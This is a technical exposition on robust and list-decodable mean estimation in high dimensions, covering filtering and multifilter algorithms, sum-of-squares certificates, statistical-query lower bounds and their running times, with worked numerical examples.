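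The statistician can run the estimator with several guesses for ε, such as 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Let f(b) be the guaranteed error for guess b. If the true value is 0.1, the estimates for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are all within their guaranteed errors of μ, so any two of them differ by at most the sum of those errors. The statistician picks the smallest guess whose estimate meets this condition with the estimate for every larger guess. The chosen guess is at most 0.1, so its estimate is within 2f(0.1) of the estimate for 0.1, and therefore within 3f(0.1) of μ. A finer grid of guesses handles values in between. In experiments by Anderson and Phillips with 20% corruption, varying the assumed value from 0.01 to 0.46 made little difference to most estimators, though gradient descent did worse when the value was too low.

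Any method needs at least one of the two bounds. Jain and colleagues show this with a dataset like the earlier one, where most values are 0 and the rest are M. If the Ms are fake, the clean variance σ² is 0, and if they are genuine, ε is 0. An error bound proportional to σ√ε would therefore require the exact mean in both cases, which is impossible because the data are the same but the means differ.

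Earlier algorithms also needed to be told how heavy the tails are. Oliveira and colleagues removed this requirement for data whose covariance matrix is known or is an unknown multiple of I. Without being told which moments are bounded, their algorithms achieve the best error that any of the bounded moments allows. For a general unknown covariance matrix, however, their guarantee is still of order √ε, even for Gaussian data. A variance of 1.2 is evidence of corruption only if the statistician knows that it should be 1. Methods based on sum-of-squares can do better but need much more computation, and *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) applies them to log-concave data, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.

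The sample also has to be large compared with d, because otherwise clean data can look corrupted. With 500 clean Gaussian points in 500 dimensions, the largest sample variance is about 4 instead of 1. Oliveira and colleagues show that the sample size should be compared with the effective rank rather than d. The effective rank is the sum of the variances over all d eigenvectors divided by the largest one. If one direction has variance 1 and the other 499 have variance 0.01, the effective rank is about 6. The sampling error for n = 5,000 is then about 0.035, compared with 0.32 if all the variances were 1. When μ has only a few nonzero coordinates, the filter needs a smaller sample if it searches only directions that involve few coordinates, as in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026).

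### Why the filter fails when clean data are a minority

None of these improvements helps when the clean points are a minority, because the filter may delete them first. Suppose 10% of the data are clean and centred on μ, and the other 90% form a fake Gaussian cluster centred 22.4 from μ. The overall mean is then 20.2 from μ and 2.24 from the fake centre. Along the line between the centres, the clean points score about 407 on average and the fake ones about 6, so the clean points have 88% of the total score. The filter therefore deletes most of their weight and returns a point near the fake centre, with an error of about 22.

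The certificate still holds in a weaker form. Let D now be the distance between the mean of the clean points and the mean of the rest. If the variance of the whole dataset is at most B in every direction, the toy formula gives α(1 − α)D² ≤ B. The overall mean is (1 − α)D from the clean mean, which is at most √((1 − α)B/α), or 3√B for α = 0.1. Low variance therefore still guarantees an error of order 1/√α, the best order for a short list under bounded covariance. But we can no longer tell from high variance which points to delete, so the multifilter may keep several overlapping subsets instead of one.

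## Efficient algorithms that return a list

When clean points are a minority, a low-variance subset of the data can still yield a good candidate if it contains enough clean points. Fast algorithms avoid an exhaustive search for such subsets and use only means and variances. They assume the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction.

A few extreme points in a finite clean sample may break this assumption, but Charikar and colleagues proved that if there are at least d clean points, some half of them has an average squared deviation from μ of at most 24 in every direction. For d = 500, the probability that no such half exists is at most 0.0004. The proofs treat that half as the clean data, so about d/α data points are enough, or 5,000 for d = 500 and α = 0.1.

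### A convex program with one parameter per point

The sample mean is the single value w that minimises the sum of the squared distances ‖x_i − w‖². The 2017 program of Charikar and colleagues gives every point its own parameter w_i instead:

minimise Σ c_i‖x_i − w_i‖² + λ·tr(Y), subject to w_iw_iᵀ ⪯ Y for every i.

The weights c_i all start at 1. The constraint keeps every w_i inside an ellipsoid around the origin. The ellipsoid's shape Y is also a variable of the program, and tr(Y) is the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes. With λ = 0, each w_i would equal x_i. A positive λ penalises a large ellipsoid and so pulls the parameters together. Fake points can influence the parameters of clean points only by changing the ellipsoid.

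Fake points can still stretch the ellipsoid a long way, so the algorithm checks whether each point has enough similar points. For each x_i, it finds the average of at least αn/2 parameters (2,500 when n = 50,000 and α = 0.1) that best fits x_i. A clean point has thousands of similar points, so the average should fit it nearly as well as its own w_i does. An isolated fake point has too few, so the average fits it much worse. Let z_i be the increase in squared distance when the average replaces w_i. The algorithm multiplies c_i by 1 − z_i/z_max and solves the program again, repeating until the ellipsoid is small enough. In each round, the clean points lose at most half as large a share of their weight as the whole dataset does, so they keep at least half of their weight to the end. A large fake cluster may survive too, but it only adds a candidate to the list.

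If μ is known to lie within distance R of the origin, the first solution has squared error of order R/√α. For R = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the error is about 56, ignoring constants. The algorithm then groups the parameters into clusters and runs the program again on each one, with the origin moved to the cluster's centre and a smaller R. By the same formula, a second run reduces the error to about 13 and a third to about 6.5. With further runs, the error approaches 1/√α ≈ 3.2.

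The grouping must keep the clean points' parameters together, even though the other parameters may lie anywhere. The algorithm therefore partitions the parameters at random, in a way that keeps any sufficiently small group together with probability at least 7/8. It repeats this many times and gives each point a parameter on which at least half of the runs roughly agree. Finally, it selects centres that each have at least αn/2 parameters nearby, spaced so that these neighbourhoods do not overlap, which limits the list to 2/α centres. One of them has error O(√(log(2/α)/α)), which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

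The same program works for other convex losses, including those used in regression. However, it relies on the ellipsoid method, and *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, 2020) describes the program's running time as polynomial but impractically high.

### Removing one cluster at a time

Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau (2020), in *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time*, start from a simpler procedure that gives each of the n points a budget of 2/(αn), for a total of 2/α.

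1. Choose weights that add up to 1, with no weight above the point's remaining budget, so that the largest variance in any direction is as small as possible.
2. Add the weighted mean to the list.
3. Subtract the weights from the budgets, and repeat until the budgets run out.

This takes 2/α rounds, or 20 for α = 0.1. At least one of the 20 candidates must be within 10/√α of μ. Suppose instead that all of them are further away. The clean points start with a total budget of 2. As long as most of it remains, some choice of weights has low variance, so the weights chosen in step 1 have low variance too. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, weights with low variance and a distant mean can put total weight at most 0.12α on the clean points. Over all 2/α rounds, the clean points therefore use at most 0.24 of their budget. This is a contradiction, because every budget has run out by then.

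Step 1 is not a convex problem, so the fast version uses a descent method on a related cost function. When the descent gets stuck, the same computation identifies points to remove, most of which are outliers. The algorithm returns O(1/α) candidates with the optimal error O(1/√α). Its running time is almost proportional to nd but also depends heavily on α. In their 2021 paper on nearly-PCA time, Diakonikolas and colleagues put the factor in α at 1/α⁶ or worse, and estimate that a tighter analysis would reduce it to about 1/α⁴.

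### The multifilter

The multifilter works without solving a convex program. Like the ordinary filter, it projects the data onto the direction of largest variance. If the projected points fall into several large groups, it continues with two overlapping subsets, chosen so that at least one keeps nearly all the clean points.

Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 for Gaussian data. Because Gaussian tails are thin, an overlap of order √log(1/α) is wide enough, and the algorithm can delete points that are far from the rest. Under bounded covariance, clean points can lie further out, so the 2020 version reduces weights gradually and uses a wider overlap when a split removes only a few points. Each round has the following steps, where C is a large constant.

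1. Project the points onto a direction v in which the variance is close to its maximum.
2. Find the interval I that leaves out at most an α/8 share of the weight at each end. Let 2I be the interval with the same centre and twice the length.
3. If the points inside 2I have variance at most C·log²(2/α), check the variance of all the points along v. If it is below 2C·log²(2/α), stop and return the weighted mean. Otherwise trim the tails: multiply the weight of each point by 1 − f/f_max, where f is its squared distance from I and f_max is the largest such value.
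4. If the points inside 2I have a larger variance, split the data. Choose a cut t and a half-width h, and continue separately with the points at or above t − h and the points below t + h.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the current weight that the two subsets keep. A split must satisfy two conditions:

p₁² + p₂² ≤ 1, and both 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ are at least 48·log₂(2/α)/h².

The first condition limits the number of subsets by keeping the sum of their squared weights at or below n². The algorithm discards any subset whose weight is below αn/2, so at most n²/(αn/2)² = 4/α² subsets can remain, or 400 for α = 0.1. Without the first condition, each side of every split could keep 90% of the weight. After 28 rounds of such splits, there would be 2²⁸ (about 270 million) subsets, and each would still weigh more than αn/2. The condition rules out these splits because 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which is more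 than 1.

The second condition limits the loss of clean points. If their mean along v is at least t, the upper subset contains every point within h of that mean. The surviving clean points have variance at most 2, so by Chebyshev's inequality they lose at most a 2/h² share of their weight. The whole dataset loses a share at least 24·log₂(2/α) times as large, or about 104 times for α = 0.1. If the clean mean is below t, the same holds for the lower subset.

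Trimming has the same guarantee. The clean mean must lie close to I, since otherwise more than an α/8 share of the weight would be on one side of I. The average of f over the clean points is therefore of constant order, while its average over all points is of order log²(1/α). Along the branch that follows the clean points, the total weight can halve only about log₂(2/α) times before the subset becomes too small. Over all these halvings, the clean points lose at most a quarter of their weight.

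### Three groups on a line

Suppose α = 0.3 and the data lie on a line. Three groups with standard deviation 1 are centred at −1,000, 0 and 1,000, and each contains 33% of the points. The remaining 1% are all at 10,000.

The interval I leaves out up to 3.75% of the weight at each end, so it runs from roughly −1,001 to 1,001. The points at 10,000 are outside 2I, but the three groups alone have a variance of about 667,000, so the algorithm splits the data. It may choose t = 0 and h = 500. The upper subset then contains the middle group, the right group and the stray points, and the lower subset contains the left and middle groups. They keep 67% and 66% of the weight, so each loses about a third, far more than the required 0.05%. The squares of these two fractions add up to 0.88.

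Each subset still contains two distant groups and splits again. This produces four subsets:

| Subset | Share of the data | Next step | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left group | 33% | stop | −1,000 |
| Middle group, from the lower half | 33% | stop | 0 |
| Middle group, from the upper half | 33% | stop | 0 |
| Right group and stray points | 34% | trim, then stop | 1,000 |

In the last subset, the stray points make up only 2.9% of the weight, so they fall outside I. The points inside 2I have a small variance, but the overall variance is about 2.3 million. Trimming reduces the stray points' weight to zero and barely changes the weight of the others.

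The list contains a good candidate whichever group is clean. The middle group appears twice because it was in the overlap of the first split. A cut in the empty space between two groups would have avoided this repetition, but in general there may be no such gap, and the overlap protects clean points whose mean lies near the cut.

### Why one of the two rules always applies

The 2020 proof shows that the data must have thin tails if no split is possible. This excludes the case in which both rules fail because a stretched-out dataset without clear groups has too much variance for trimming and no permissible split.

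Suppose that 0.01% of the weight lies above some point x. We can choose h just large enough for a loss of 0.01% to satisfy the second condition, and place t at x − h. If no split is possible, the first condition fails, so more than √0.0001 = 1% of the weight lies above x − 2h. Repeating the argument from there gives 10%, then 32%, then 56%, so four steps are enough to pass the median. The steps also get shorter, because a larger loss permits a smaller h. Therefore x cannot be very far from the median.

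In general, the share of the weight at distance s or more from the median is at most of order log(1/α)/s². This bound limits the variance inside 2I to order log²(1/α), so the trimming rule applies.

When the algorithm stops on the right branch, the variance is of order log²(1/α) and the clean points hold at least about an α fraction of the weight. The weak form of the variance certificate then gives an error of O(log(1/α)/√α). Each round takes time close to nd. A round may remove only one point, so a branch can have n rounds, and there may be O(1/α²) branches, which gives a worst-case total of Õ(n²d/α²). Diakonikolas and colleagues expect far fewer rounds on reasonable data. They also suggest replacing the squares in the first condition with a power slightly above 1, which would cut the number of branches to little more than 1/α.

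### Pruning the list

A list of 400 candidates for α = 0.1 is much longer than necessary. To shorten it, the algorithm goes through the candidates in order and keeps each one only if it is further than a set distance from every candidate already kept. In the three-group example, this removes the second 0.

The distance is a large constant times log(1/α)/√α. If pruning removes the best candidate, some remaining candidate is within that distance of it, so the error grows by at most a constant factor. The comparisons take O(d/α³) time, which is only about 500,000 operations, ignoring constants, for d = 500 and α = 0.1.

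The remaining list has at most 4/α candidates, or 40 in this case, by the same overlap argument as for plausible means. The argument works because every candidate is the mean of a low-variance subset with at least αn/2 of the weight. Keeping only well-separated points from an arbitrary set would not guarantee a short list, since an adversary could scatter thousands of points far apart.

### Searching a small subspace

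The algorithms so far look for the clusters. The University of Washington's *Lecture 10* (2025) describes another approach, a simplified version of the 2021 nearly-PCA-time algorithm. It first finds the few directions in which the possible means can differ, and then searches only those.

In low dimensions, a random choice of O(1/α) data points gives a good list, with error of order √d. If d is of order 1/α, this is the optimal error O(1/√α). For large d, it is enough to find a subspace V with about 1/α dimensions that contains nearly all of the difference between μ and the overall mean m. The algorithm then estimates μ using m outside V and random data points inside V.

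V is good enough if every direction perpendicular to it has variance at most C, because the weak form of the variance certificate then implies that μ and m differ by at most √(C/α) in each of those directions. So V can be the span of the top k = 10/α eigenvectors, as long as all the other eigenvalues are at most C.

Separate clusters do not cause difficulties for this algorithm. Ten clusters of equal size in 500 dimensions have centres that differ in at most nine directions, so at most nine eigenvalues can be large. V can hold k = 100 directions, so the algorithm does not need to delete any points. It also does not need to delete any in the example where the ordinary filter failed, with 10% clean points and 90% in a fake cluster. That dataset has one direction of high variance, which the algorithm puts into V without deciding which cluster is fake.

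More than k large eigenvalues are a sign of outliers that can be removed safely. For example, let α = 0.1 and suppose that half of the data form 101 tight clumps. Each contains 0.5% of the points and lies 100 units from μ in its own perpendicular direction. None of the clumps is large enough to be the clean data, but together they produce 101 large eigenvalues. The algorithm then filters, using the score

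τ_i = ‖Σ_V^(−1/2) Π_V(x_i − m)‖²,

where Π_V projects onto V and Σ_V is the covariance matrix of the projected data. Multiplying by Σ_V^(−1/2) rescales V so that the data have variance 1 in each of its k directions. The average score is therefore exactly k, or 100. In this example the clump points score about 196 and the clean points about 2.

Rescaling prevents a single direction from dominating the scores, which would be dangerous if the clean points were the distant group in that direction. After rescaling, the average clean score is at most k/C + 1/α. The first term comes from the scatter of the clean points, whose variance is at most 1 in directions where the data have variance at least C. The second comes from their displacement. If a group with a tenth of the data has a large displacement, it also increases the variance by which the algorithm divides. For α = 0.1 and C = 11, the bound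 is 9 + 10 = 19, compared with an average of 100 for all points.

### Keeping enough clean points

When only a tenth of the data are clean, it is not enough to remove more corrupted weight than clean weight, as the ordinary filter does. A filter that removed two corrupted points for every clean one would have no clean points left after removing 30% of the data.

The subspace algorithm has a stricter requirement. Whenever it removes a fraction x of the data, it may remove at most a fraction x/2 of the clean points. The scores above satisfy this. Since 1 − x/2 is at least √(1 − x), when a fraction β of the original data remains, at least a fraction √β of the clean points remains. The lecture calls such a dataset saturated. For β = 0.25, at least half of the clean points remain, and the clean fraction has risen from 10% to at least 20%.

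Deleting clean points can increase the variance of the rest, to at most 1/√β. The clean fraction has meanwhile risen to at least α/√β. The error is of the order of the square root of the variance divided by the clean fraction:

√((1/√β) / (α/√β)) = 1/√α.

The two effects cancel, so the final error has the optimal order however much data the algorithm removes. The remaining clean points cannot outnumber all the remaining points, so β must be at least α² (1% for α = 0.1), and the algorithm cannot remove everything. As β falls, the algorithm raises its threshold C in proportion to 1/√β to allow for the larger variance of the clean points.

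The random points give a list that is too long, and a version of pruning shortens it. As in the last step of the 2017 program, a candidate stays on the list only if it has enough data points near it and is far enough from the other candidates.

### Reducing the number of rounds

Diakonikolas and colleagues call the full version of this algorithm SIFT, for subspace isotropic filtering. Each round computes the top k eigenvectors (k-PCA), which takes Õ(nd/α) time. In the worst case there are n rounds, so the total time is Õ(n²d/α).

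Their faster version needs only a number of rounds polynomial in log n and log d. Like the method of Dong and colleagues for a clean majority, it scores many directions at once, but it is designed to reduce the sum of the k largest eigenvalues instead of only the largest. About log d rounds are enough to halve this sum, with two exceptions. If the total weight falls by half, the algorithm starts a new phase. If the k-th eigenvalue drops below half of the largest one, the algorithm sets the top k directions aside and continues in the remaining ones. Each exception can occur only a logarithmic number of times.

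The directions set aside form a subspace with about k·log d dimensions, somewhat more than the random choice of points can handle. Running the slower SIFT on a smaller sample inside this subspace solves the problem and adds Õ(1/α⁶) to the running time. The added time matters only if 1/α is larger than about √d, which for d = 500 means a clean fraction below about 4%. A variant avoids the extra time but increases the error by a factor of √log(1/α).

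In *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) reduced the running time below nd/α. That time had looked like a natural limit, because the standard method for separating k clusters also computes k principal directions. They returned to the multifilter, which needs only one-dimensional projections, and made two main changes.

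The first reduces the number of rounds. The original multifilter always projects onto the top eigenvector, and a single outlier can determine that direction. The new algorithm projects onto random directions, weighted towards high variance by the covariance matrix raised to the power log d. In 500 dimensions log d is about 6.2, so a direction with twice the variance of another gets a coefficient about 74 times as large. Several such projections detect outliers in many directions, so the number of successive rounds grows only with a power of log d.

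The second change reduces the work in each round. The 2020 multifilter stores a weight for every data point in every branch, so 100 branches take 100 times as long to process as one. The new version stores only a subset of the points in each branch, and it removes points at random instead of reducing their weights. A branch with a tenth of the data takes a tenth as long, and the algorithm controls the splits so that processing all the branches takes little longer than processing the full dataset. The running time is O(n^(1+c)·d) for any fixed c > 0, and the error is again O(log(1/α)/√α).

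The table compares the algorithms. The last column gives the running times for n = 50,000, d = 500 and α = 0.1. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the methods scale but does not predict actual times.

| Algorithm | List size | Error | Running time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex program, 2017 | O(1/α) | √(log(1/α)/α) | polynomial | – |
| One cluster at a time, 2020 | O(1/α) | 1/√α | nd/α⁴ with the tighter analysis | 3 × 10¹¹ |
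| Multifilter, 2020 | O(1/α²), or O(1/α) after pruning | log(1/α)/√α | n²d/α² | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| SIFT, 2021 | O(1/α) | 1/√α | n²d/α | 1 × 10¹³ |
| Fast SIFT, 2021 | O(1/α) | 1/√α | nd/α + 1/α⁶ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Fast SIFT, variant | O(1/α) | √(log(1/α)/α) | nd/α | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Almost-linear multifilter, 2021 | O(1/α) | log(1/α)/√α | n^(1+c)·d | 7 × 10⁷ for c = 0.1 |

The dataset contains nd = 2.5 × 10⁷ numbers, so the last algorithm could not be made much faster. Fast SIFT is slower when α is small but has the better error bound. The multifilter's n² is a worst-case bound on the number of rounds, so its actual disadvantage may be much smaller.

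### Sparse means

All these algorithms need a sample that grows in proportion to d. If at most s of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero, far fewer points can be enough. *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gave the first efficient algorithm for this case. It replaces the data points with the differences between pairs of points. The difference between two clean points has mean zero whatever μ is, so the algorithm can look for suspicious directions without knowing μ. At α = 0.1, about 1% of the pairs consist of two clean points. The filter considers only directions that involve at most s coordinates. The remaining pairs may come from several clusters, so a second step recovers groups of original points from them. The algorithm then keeps the s largest coordinates of each group's mean. The required sample size is (s·log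 d)^{O(t)}/α for a fixed moment degree t, so it depends on d only through log d. However, the algorithm needs stronger assumptions, namely light tails and bounds on the t-th moments that it can verify. A lower bound for statistical query algorithms suggests that efficient methods cannot avoid a factor of s^{Ω(t)} in the sample size.

A clean majority makes the sparse problem easier. In September 2026, *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* gave an algorithm for heavy-tailed data with error O(s^(1/(2q))·√ε), where q is an adjustable parameter. It runs in time d²·s^{O(q)}/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For s = 5, raising q from 1 to 3 reduces the factor s^(1/(2q)) from 2.2 to 1.3 but slows the algorithm.

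### Lists as a first step

A short list can also be the starting point for a more accurate answer, as in the high-accuracy method of Chen and colleagues. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) uses a list to compute a single estimate even when more than half of the samples are corrupted. This is possible because the paper considers only a restricted kind of corruption, under which the statistician can still identify μ. The algorithm first computes a list as if the corruption were arbitrary. For each pair of candidates, it then projects the data onto the line through both and estimates the mean along that line with a robust one-dimensional method. It uses these estimates to eliminate the poor candidates. A list of 20 candidates has 190 pairs, so the selection needs only 190 one-dimensional estimates, whatever the dimension of the data.

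## Greater accuracy from higher moments, and its computing cost

The fast list algorithms use only means and variances, and their errors are at best of order 1/√α. For Gaussian data, a short list can in principle have an error of order √log(1/α). At α = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the error would be about 3 instead of 100. Algorithms that use higher moments (averages of higher powers of the data) can close most of this gap, but they need far more data and time.

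### What the variance misses

Suppose 1% of the data are clean and come from N(μ, I), where μ lies 4.95 from the origin in some direction v. The adversary gives its own points mean −0.05 and variance 0.75 along v and makes them standard normal in every perpendicular direction. The two groups are then 5 apart. Along v, the whole dataset has mean 0.01 × 4.95 − 0.99 × 0.05 = 0 and variance

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 5² = 1.

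The dataset therefore has mean 0 and covariance matrix I for every direction v, so an algorithm that uses only these quantities has no information about v. It can report 0, with an error of 4.95, but has no basis for a better guess, and in 500 dimensions a short list of random guesses would not help.

The adversary can widen the gap between the groups by giving all its points the same value along v. Its points then have no variance of their own in that direction, so the gap can grow to 1/√α = 10 before the total variance exceeds 1. In their 2017 paper on list decoding, Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this obstacle as inherent to methods based on variance.

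The fourth moment, the average fourth power, does reveal the displaced group. In the example with a gap of 5, it is 9.2, compared with 3 for a standard normal variable. The clean points are only 1% of the data but contribute 7.5 of this total, because the fourth power of their coordinate along v averages about 750. The adversary's points contribute the other 1.7. The sixth moment is about 255, compared with 15 for a standard normal.

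In general, moving an α fraction of the data by a distance s adds about αs^t to the t-th moment. The t-th moment of a standard normal is at most t^(t/2), so the shift becomes detectable once s exceeds roughly √t·α^(−1/t). The table gives this distance, without constants. The last column gives the number of rows, about d^(t/2), in the matrix needed to examine these moments in every direction at once.

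| Moment degree t | Distance at α = 0.01 | Distance at α = 0.0001 | Matrix rows for d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 141 | 500 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 20 | 250,000 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 16 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 4 × 10²¹ |

Most of the gain comes from moving to fourth moments. The error is smallest when t, the highest moment used, is about 2 log(1/α). It is then of order √log(1/α), the best possible for a short list. At α = 0.01, this t is about 9, and moments above that bring no further improvement.

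### A multifilter that uses polynomials

Checking the fourth moment along one direction is easy, but there are too many directions to try. A random direction in 500 dimensions typically has an inner product of about 0.045 with v, so the data projected onto it look almost perfectly normal.

The 2017 algorithm searches over polynomials instead. A polynomial of degree k is a weighted sum of products of up to k coordinates. Its variance depends on averages of products of up to 2k coordinates, so the moment degree is t = 2k. The algorithm computes the overall mean m and looks for a polynomial whose average or variance is much larger than it would be for data from N(m, I). Finding this polynomial is an eigenvalue problem, as in the ordinary filter, but the matrix has about d^k rows. In the example above, the polynomial (v·x)² − 1 has variance 8.2, compared with 2 for standard normal data.

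If no polynomial of degree k is suspicious, m is within α^(−1/(2k)) = α^(−1/t) of μ, up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the suspicious polynomial's values to split the data into overlapping subsets or remove outliers, as the basic multifilter does with projections onto a line. It returns O(1/α) candidates in time (d/α)^{O(t)}.

It is hard to know how much a polynomial should vary on the clean points, because its variance can depend on the unknown mean μ. A linear function v·x has variance 1 whatever μ is, but x², with x drawn from N(μ, 1), has variance 2 + 4μ². If the current estimate of the mean is 0, the predicted variance of x² is 2, but a clean group with mean 5 has a variance of 102. A large observed variance may therefore come from outliers or from a poor estimate of the mean, and splitting the data as if the variance should be 2 could break up the clean group.

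Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this problem without knowing μ. They write the clean variance of the polynomial in terms of squares of other polynomials evaluated at μ, such as (2μ)² in the example, and then use independence to check whether these values are large. If x and y are two independent clean points on a line, xy averages μ². Similarly, each polynomial in μ can be replaced by a function of several data points that is linear in each point and whose average over independent clean points equals the polynomial's value at μ.

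The algorithm fills in this function's data points one at a time. At each step the function is linear in the new point, so the algorithm can predict how much it should vary on clean data. If the values jump at some step, the algorithm uses their spread to split the data. If they never jump, the clean variance of the original polynomial is close to the predicted value, and the algorithm can safely filter with that polynomial.

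For a fixed t, the running time is polynomial in d and 1/α. The 2017 paper suggests that the method may be practical for small degrees, since it needs only eigenvalue computations. Getting close to the best possible error, √log(1/α), requires k of order log(1/α). The running time is then (d/α)^{O(log(1/α))}, and the proved error is about log^(3/2)(1/α). Ignoring constants, this bound is 9.9 at α = 0.01, almost the same as the 1/√α = 10 of the variance methods. At α = 10⁻⁶ it is 51, compared with 1,000. The high-degree version therefore has a clearly better guarantee only when clean data are very scarce.

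### Certifying moment bounds

Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer, and independently Hopkins and Li, developed another approach around the same time, based on the sum-of-squares method. It searches for the clean points directly. Each data point gets an unknown w_i, which the equation w_i² = w_i restricts to 1 (selected) or 0 (not selected). The w_i must add up to αn, and the selected points must have a bounded t-th moment in every direction.

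Solving these equations exactly could take exponential time. The sum-of-squares method solves a relaxed version, which replaces values for the unknowns with a table of numbers. These numbers are treated as averages of products of the unknowns. They must satisfy every constraint that can be derived, using only low-degree polynomials, from the equations and the fact that squares are never negative. Solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, can produce such a table.

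The method works if the proof that the selected points have a mean near μ can be written with low-degree polynomials and squares. Every step of that proof then also holds for the table, so the algorithm can read its estimates from the table. Chen and colleagues used the same approach when only a bare majority of the points were clean.

One step of the proof needs a bound on the clean data's t-th moment in every direction. This means that

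B^t‖v‖^t − E[(v·(X − μ))^t]

must never be negative, for a fixed number B and any vector v. For t of 4 or more, checking such a condition is believed to be computationally hard in the worst case. But if the expression can be written as a sum of squared polynomials in v, it clearly cannot be negative, and the sum of squares serves as a short certificate.

Suppose each point has two coordinates, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average fourth power of v·X is v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴. Subtracting this from 3(v₁² + v₂²)² leaves

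2v₁⁴ + 2v₂⁴ = (√2·v₁²)² + (√2·v₂²)²,

which is a sum of squares. This certifies that the fourth moment in any direction of length 1 is at most 3, without checking the directions one by one.

For years, researchers knew such certificates only for special classes of distributions, such as those with independent coordinates or with the same shape in every direction. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, proved that they exist for every subgaussian distribution, meaning one whose tails in every direction are at least as thin as a Gaussian's, up to a constant scale. The certified moment bound is of the right order for every even t.

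Many experts had expected the opposite. Under a common hardness assumption, the small-set expansion hypothesis, for any fixed degree there are distributions with Gaussian-like moments up to that degree but no useful certificate even for their fourth moments. These examples do not contradict the theorem, because a subgaussian distribution must satisfy the moment bounds at every degree.

The proof uses a duality theorem to show that a certificate exists, without constructing the squares. According to the theorem, a certificate exists unless some table of pretended averages over directions v violates the moment bound. No table can do this for Gaussian data. Diakonikolas and colleagues extend the result to subgaussian data with a theorem by Michel Talagrand. For any set of linear functions, the average of the largest value is at most a constant factor higher for subgaussian data than for Gaussian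 data. A t-th moment is not linear in the data, so they use Hölder's inequality to rewrite it as the largest value of a set of linear functions.

As a result, the sum-of-squares algorithm works for all subgaussian clean data. It returns O(1/α) candidates with an error of order √t·α^(−1/t), where t is a power of 2. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms for this general class had errors of order 1/√α. When clean data are the majority, the same approach gives a single estimate with an error of order √t·ε^(1−1/t), which is smaller than the filter's √ε when ε is small.

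These algorithms need a number of samples polynomial in d^t and 1/α, and their running time is nd raised to a power that is polynomial in t. Reaching the optimal error √log(1/α) requires t of order log(1/α), and therefore about d^{O(log(1/α))} samples. Even the smaller matrices of the polynomial multifilter would have 6 × 10¹⁰ rows at t = 8 and d = 500. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore asked in 2024 whether faster methods exist that avoid large convex programs. For example, they asked whether an algorithm for subgaussian data with a clean majority could reach error O(ε^(3/4)) with about d² samples, in close to the time needed to read the data.

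### Why finding a hidden direction seems to be hard

A proof that no fast algorithm exists would also prove that P ≠ NP. Researchers instead prove lower bounds for broad classes of algorithms.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm accesses data only by choosing bounded functions of a single data point and receiving each function's average up to some tolerance τ. Estimating such an average from data takes about 1/τ² samples, so a tolerance of d⁻⁴ corresponds to about d⁸ samples. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* notes that the model covers spectral methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search. The filter also has an SQ version.

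The hard datasets in these proofs resemble the example with α = 0.01. The data follow a distribution A along a secret direction v and are standard normal in all perpendicular directions. In the example, A had the same first two moments as N(0, 1). The 2017 paper on list decoding constructs an A that matches the first t moments of N(0, 1), even though an α fraction of A comes from N(s, 1), with s of order (tα)^(−1/t). Every polynomial of degree at most t then has the same average on the data as on pure Gaussian noise, so these averages cannot be used to distinguish the two.

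Higher-degree averages do depend on v, but only weakly unless the algorithm already has a good guess for v. The proof uses a measure of how similar the datasets for two secret directions, v and v′, look beyond what they share with Gaussian noise. This similarity is about |v·v′|^(t+1), which is about 0.045⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, for typical directions in 500 dimensions with t = 4. A single query with a larger tolerance can rule out only a few of the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions.

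To return a list with error below a small multiple of α^(−1/t), an SQ algorithm must use a tolerance of about d^(−Ω(t)), make a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or return an exponentially long list. The known algorithms' running times also contain a factor of d^{O(t)}, so their dependence on d has the same form as the SQ lower bound. Reaching an error of √log(1/α) requires t to grow as α falls, so no fixed power of d is enough.

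Even within the SQ model, the bound is informative only when d is large enough to outweigh a factor of exp(O(α^(−2/t))) in the allowed tolerance. This factor is about 22,000 for α = 0.01 and t = 4 if the hidden constant is 1. The bound also rules out only fast SQ algorithms. An exponential-time algorithm can test a fine grid of directions individually, and a number of samples proportional to d is then enough for fixed α.

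### The same barrier when clean data are the majority

With a clean majority, the efficient filter for N(μ, I) has error O(ε√log(1/ε)) under strong contamination, while the best possible error is O(ε). The 2016 paper on statistical query (SQ) lower bounds proves that any SQ algorithm with error O(ε) has complexity at least d^{Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε))}. It also gives an algorithm that achieves this error in time d^{O(√log(1/ε))}, ignoring factors that depend only on ε.

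These exponents grow very slowly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, log^(1/4)(1/ε) is about 1.5 and √log(1/ε) is 2.1. At ε = 10⁻⁶ they are 1.9 and 3.7. The lower bound rules out a fixed polynomial running time as ε tends to zero, but it gives little indication of the running time at ε = 0.01, especially since the constants in the exponents are unknown.

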